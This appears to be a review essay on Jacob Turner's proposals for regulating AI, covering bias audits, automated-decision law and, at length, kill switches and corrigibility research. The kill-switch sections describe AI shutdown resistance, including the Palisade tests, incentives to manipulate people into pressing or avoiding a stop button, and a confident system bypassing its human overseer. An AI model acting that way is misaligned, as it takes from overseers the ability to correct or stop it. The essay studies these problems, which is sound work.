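According to Dent-Spargo's review, Turner wants AI systems checked for bias while they are still being designed, either by a specialist panel or by an AI audit program. Dent-Spargo also reports Turner's view that AI is unlikely ever to be completely free of bias and should reflect the values of the society that created it. A society's values can differ from its habits, though, and a program can pick up the habits. Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan found in a 2017 paper, which Turner cites, that a program trained on ordinary web text associated women's names with family and men's with careers.

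A reviewer could use a test called counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A decision about the nurse passes if, given everything known about her, each outcome would have been just as likely had she been a man. If women more often work part-time after having children, the reviewer must not only change "female" to "male" on her form but also estimate what her work history would have been as a man, then run the network on that history. The bank's decision could fail this test even if its network isn't given the applicant's sex.

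The weakness is that the reviewer needs a model of how sex affects careers, and nobody can observe the nurse's life as a man. People may also disagree about which effects a lender should ignore. Silvia Chiappa and Thomas Gillam responded in 2018 with a version that corrects only for the causal paths someone has judged unfair, so it depends on a prior moral judgment, as Turner's test does. A bank might have to disregard the effect of sex on part-time work but could still count the nurse's debts.

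From 2 December 2027, Article 10 of the EU AI Act will require a weaker form of design-stage review for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used for credit scoring. Providers will have to use relevant and sufficiently representative data, examine it for biases likely to cause harm or unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The Act does not prescribe counterfactual fairness or any other single fairness metric.

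To check whether postcodes are standing in for ethnicity, a bank needs to know the ethnicity of at least some applicants, and the GDPR specially protects that data. The 2026 amendments replaced Article 10's narrow permission with a wider one in a new Article 4a. In the Future of Life Institute's text, providers of high-risk systems may use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including artificial data, would not work. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Deployers and the makers of other AI systems may do the same, but Article 4a does not require them to look for bias.

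Article 4a also bars other parties from accessing the data. This protects applicants, but it would make Turner's specialist panel harder to set up, because outside reviewers might have to rely on the bank's own calculations.

Fountain Court Chambers reports that in 2022–23 Turner acted for the first AI company that the UK data protection regulator investigated for alleged algorithmic bias. The regulator decided not to take enforcement action or publish anything, so other companies cannot learn from the case what the regulator would accept.

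## The kill switch and limits on what AI may decide

Even if a bank fully explains a refusal and tests its network for bias, the nurse may still object that a machine made the decision. Turner's law of limitation would keep AI out of some decisions, or let it act only with a person's approval, known as having a "human in the loop". Turner cites an obituary of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a computer reported that American missiles were on their way. Petrov correctly decided that it was a false alarm.

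Petrov had good reason to doubt the machine's report of five missiles, because he thought a real attack would involve far more. A bank clerk who approves two hundred automated refusals a day rarely has such a good reason to doubt one.

### Weapons and loans

In August 2017, 116 experts, including Elon Musk, called for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. In *We should regulate, not ban killer robots*, Turner compared the experts to King Canute ordering back the sea. He argued that China, Russia and the United States were already developing such weapons and would not give up the advantage. He added that a ban on one application is hard to maintain when the same AI has many uses. IBM's Watson program, for example, won a television quiz and was then used in medicine, law and cooking.

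Two treaties in the notes to his book show that the second argument is better. By 2018, 164 countries had joined the Ottawa Treaty against landmines, but the United States, Russia, China and India had not. All four accepted a 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, so great powers sometimes give up a weapon. But a blinding laser is easy to recognise and has few other uses, whereas software that picks targets may share most of its code with software that finds earthquake survivors.

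The obvious alternative is to require human control, but governments can interpret that requirement loosely. Under the British military policy that Turner quotes, weapons will "always be under human control", but some defensive systems may run automatically once a person has set their parameters. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

For civilian decisions, the most important limit is Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right "not to be subject to" serious automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed about whether this was a right to object or a ban. If it is a right to object, the nurse's bank may refuse thousands of people automatically and need only involve a human when someone complains. If it is a ban, the bank may run the system only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the applicant explicitly consents. Turner called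 it a right to object, but added that it might make human input mandatory for bank loans, which sounds more like a ban.

The EU's Court of Justice read the rule as a ban in the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that the calculation is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and that the ban applies whether or not the person invokes it. A bank therefore takes a legal risk if it has a clerk sign off every score.

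The UK has moved the other way. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that generally permit automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets people comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The stricter rule still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A British nurse would therefore usually have to ask for a human review after she had been refused.

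The British rule leaves it to the applicant to complain, and many people never do. But a complaint at least gives the reviewer something specific to look for. A clerk who has to approve every decision may end up approving whatever the system proposes, a tendency known as automation bias. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a warning that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea".

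### What a kill switch is for

A kill switch is for stopping a system that is already doing damage, whereas a limit on use applies before the system acts. Turner requires the interruption to be safe, so cutting the power to a self-driving car on a motorway would not qualify.

The obvious purpose of a kill switch is to stop harm, but Turner also links it to theories of punishment, and his notes cite the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The legal scholar Gervais draws on this part of the book in *Towards an effective transnational regulation of AI* (2021). Courts punish with fines and prison, which don't work directly on a machine. Deactivation is the nearest substitute. While the machine is off, engineers can debug its code, which resembles rehabilitation. Deactivation also resembles imprisoning a dangerous person to protect the public. Deterrence fits badly, because switching off one machine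 doesn't affect others unless someone has designed them to take it into account.

Retribution is harder to dismiss. The philosopher John Danaher described a "retribution gap" that arises when a robot causes harm. People want to blame someone, but the robot is not a suitable target and its makers may have done nothing wrong. Turner recalls in his notes that in 1661 the restored English monarchy dug up three of the men responsible for executing Charles I, tried the corpses for treason and put their heads on stakes. He suggests that this arguably met a social need, because people saw justice being done.

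Perhaps it did, but punishing a corpse placed no burden on the living. A company that could satisfy an angry public by ceremonially deleting a faulty system might likewise escape questions about who released it and why. The stronger case for the switch is that it stops harm and allows repairs.

### Why the switch might fail

In a talk published as *The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro predicted that even a chess robot would resist being turned off unless its designers were very careful. If the robot chooses whichever action leads to the most victories, it will rate a shutdown poorly because it wins no games while it is off. It would therefore resist even if nobody gave it a fear of death. Asimov had to write self-preservation into his robots as a separate law, but Omohundro's argument implies that it follows from almost any goal.

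The argument applies only to systems that can plan ways to avoid being switched off. A network that scores loan applications cannot do this, so an ordinary power switch will stop it. In Palisade Research's 2025 tests, summarised in *AI Shows Evidence Of Self-Preservation Behavior*, several advanced models sometimes resisted shutdown, although critics blamed ambiguous prompts for some of the results.

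Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the desired property its name. A corrigible system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it. It doesn't deceive them, it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and it builds only systems that are corrigible too. For a shutdown button, they listed five requirements. The system's goals should make it:

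1. shut down when someone presses the button;
2. do nothing to prevent the press;
3. do nothing to cause the press;
4. build only successors that also obey the button;
5. otherwise pursue its normal task.

Rewarding an AI system for shutting down can give it a reason to cause or prevent a shutdown. Suppose it expects 10 points from carrying on with its work. If a shutdown earns 4, the system gains by keeping people away from the switch. If a shutdown earns 15, it gains by getting someone to use the switch, and behaving alarmingly might be the quickest way. Only a reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, and that figure changes whenever the system expects more or less from continuing. Gervais cites a similar warning from Turner, that AI may learn to manipulate people into using the switch or leaving it alone.

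Stuart Armstrong had proposed continually adjusting the system's reward so that it always expects as much from shutting down as from carrying on. Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, found two faults in a version of this proposal. In one example, a system that writes software for heavy construction machinery will not give up even the smallest amount of reward to make the machinery obey the shutdown button, because the adjustment fully makes up for any loss if a shutdown goes badly.

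The other fault is that the system may arrange its own shutdown. Suppose the system gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The system could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so carrying on would always be worth 10. Because the adjustment makes a shutdown worth the same as carrying on, the system would value both outcomes at 10, and it would build the arm.

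They also rejected adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because a system with a reason to deceive would look for a form of deception that the penalty's definition had missed. They compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element. They found no design that met all five requirements. Nayebi (2026) still uses the same five to define corrigibility.

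A kill switch may not fully shut down even a perfectly obedient AI system, because copies of it may be running elsewhere. In a passage that Gervais quotes, Turner contrasts AI with "an individual human, who can only be killed once", whereas a system may exist in many versions spread over a wide area. Gervais suggests making users install updates, perhaps as a condition of insuring a self-driving car. That could work for cars, because their owners need insurance, but it would do little about a model that thousands of people have downloaded and run on their own computers.

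### Learning nothing from an interruption

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, a human shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns about 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner considers the outdoor job more important. For the same reason, a robot that could disable its shutdown button might learn to do so.

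In the first of the solution's three steps, pressing the button temporarily replaces the robot's behaviour with a fixed routine, such as stopping. The interruption then looks like the robot's own choice of action rather than a feature of the warehouse.

Second, the robot must not learn from the forced action. Some learning methods already meet this condition. Q-learning, for example, calculates the value of going outside from the best action available there, which is carrying a box, even if the robot is forced to do something else. Sarsa does not meet the condition because it uses the action the robot actually takes next, so each forced stop lowers the value of going outside. Orseau and Armstrong corrected Sarsa by having it use an action the robot might have chosen without the interruption.

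Third, the robot must still explore enough to learn its job, and constant interruptions could prevent this. In the mathematical model, the robot can therefore ignore some presses of the button at first, but its chance of obeying rises towards 100% over time. That may be acceptable when training in a simulation, but it would be alarming in a warehouse with people in it.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that, under these conditions, the robot eventually learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it has no reason to avoid the button or seek it out. The proof assumes the designers chose the right rewards, and for Q-learning and Sarsa it also assumes the robot can always recover from its mistakes. They left open whether the result extends to "policy-search" methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Much of the reinforcement learning used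 on today's language models relies on such methods. A language model's training text also describes off switches, so the model could infer what one does without ever being interrupted.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide whether to stop it.

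Suppose a company's purchasing system must decide whether to cancel a supply contract. Cancelling would either gain the company €10,000 or cost it €12,000, and the system assigns the two outcomes equal probability. The finance director knows more about the supplier. The table gives the results in thousands of euros.

| The system's choice | If cancelling is worth +10 | If cancelling is worth −12 | Average |
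|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −12 | −1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a director who is always right | +10 | 0 | +5 |
| Defer to a director who errs 30% of the time | +7 | −3.6 | +1.7 |

Deferring to a perfect director is worth most because she stops the plan only when it would lose money. Her decision gives the system information it lacks, so keeping the switch working serves the system's own goal. A director who errs 30% of the time approves a good plan only 70% of the time, so a good plan is worth 7 on average. She also approves a bad plan 30% of the time, for an average loss of 3.6. Deferring remains better than the alternatives until her error rate reaches about 45%.

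Now suppose the system is certain that cancelling is worth +10. Acting at once yields 10, and so does deferring to a perfect director, so the system gains nothing by disabling the switch. Deferring to the director who errs 30% of the time yields only 7, so the system gains 3 by bypassing her. With these figures, acting alone becomes the better choice once the system is about 74% confident that the plan is good. If it is confident but wrong, it will bypass the director when she needs to be able to stop it.

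Sometimes the machine should ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. They also assume that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, which is a milder pattern of error than a flat 30%. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms in a related model that, if the human's judgment is imperfect, the machine will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain.

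*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance in how much doubt designers should build into a machine, because one that is too unsure keeps asking and becomes too inefficient to be useful. In the simulations in the original paper on the game, this inefficiency grew as the machine had more actions to choose from, which is a problem for general-purpose systems.

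The model also assumes that the human's decision is the machine's only source of information. If the purchasing system could read the supplier's accounts, it might disable the switch and use the accounts to decide for itself. Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection, imagining a machine built to maximise people's inner satisfaction but unsure what produces it. The machine might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Uncertainty keeps a machine from disabling its switch only if the machine treats a person's decision to use the switch as evidence that its plan is wrong.

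### Stop buttons in law

The law already requires kill switches in some industries. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. EU law also requires emergency stops on most machinery, including factory robots. These requirements work well partly because someone knows exactly what to stop, and because cancelling an order or stopping a robot arm is usually safe.

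The EU AI Act extends the idea to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people assigned to oversee a system be able to disregard or reverse its output and to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must stop "in a safe state", which depends on its use. The nurse's bank could pause its scoring network and have staff read the applications, but a system that controls a crane must put down its load before stopping.

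The overseers must also understand the system's limits and remain aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law may waive this requirement for police and border authorities if it would be disproportionate.

The duty to let people stop a system applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and it will not bind stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027. Article 14 does not explicitly address a system that interferes with its own stop button. A provider could hardly claim that people can "effectively" oversee such a system, but a regulator would have to test for such interference to find it.

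California came close to imposing a broader duty in 2024, when its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. Before training began, the developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training, the model and any modified versions under its control. It would also have required developers to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The duty did not extend to copies outside the developer's control, which was realistic but left Turner's problem of multiple copies unsolved.

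Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost rather than by whether they were used in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Use is the better criterion for most of Turner's rules, because a small model can make loan decisions as unfairly as a large one. Size and cost make more sense as criteria for a kill switch, because the systems most able to plan ways around one are likely to be large general-purpose models. Article 14 covers those models only when they are part of a high-risk system.

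California's Senate Bill 53, passed instead in 2025, makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require a shutdown capability. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That would end sales and official access but would not stop copies people had already downloaded. Gervais has proposed the widest duty, a kill switch in every AI system as a precaution, though he considers switches necessary but not sufficient.
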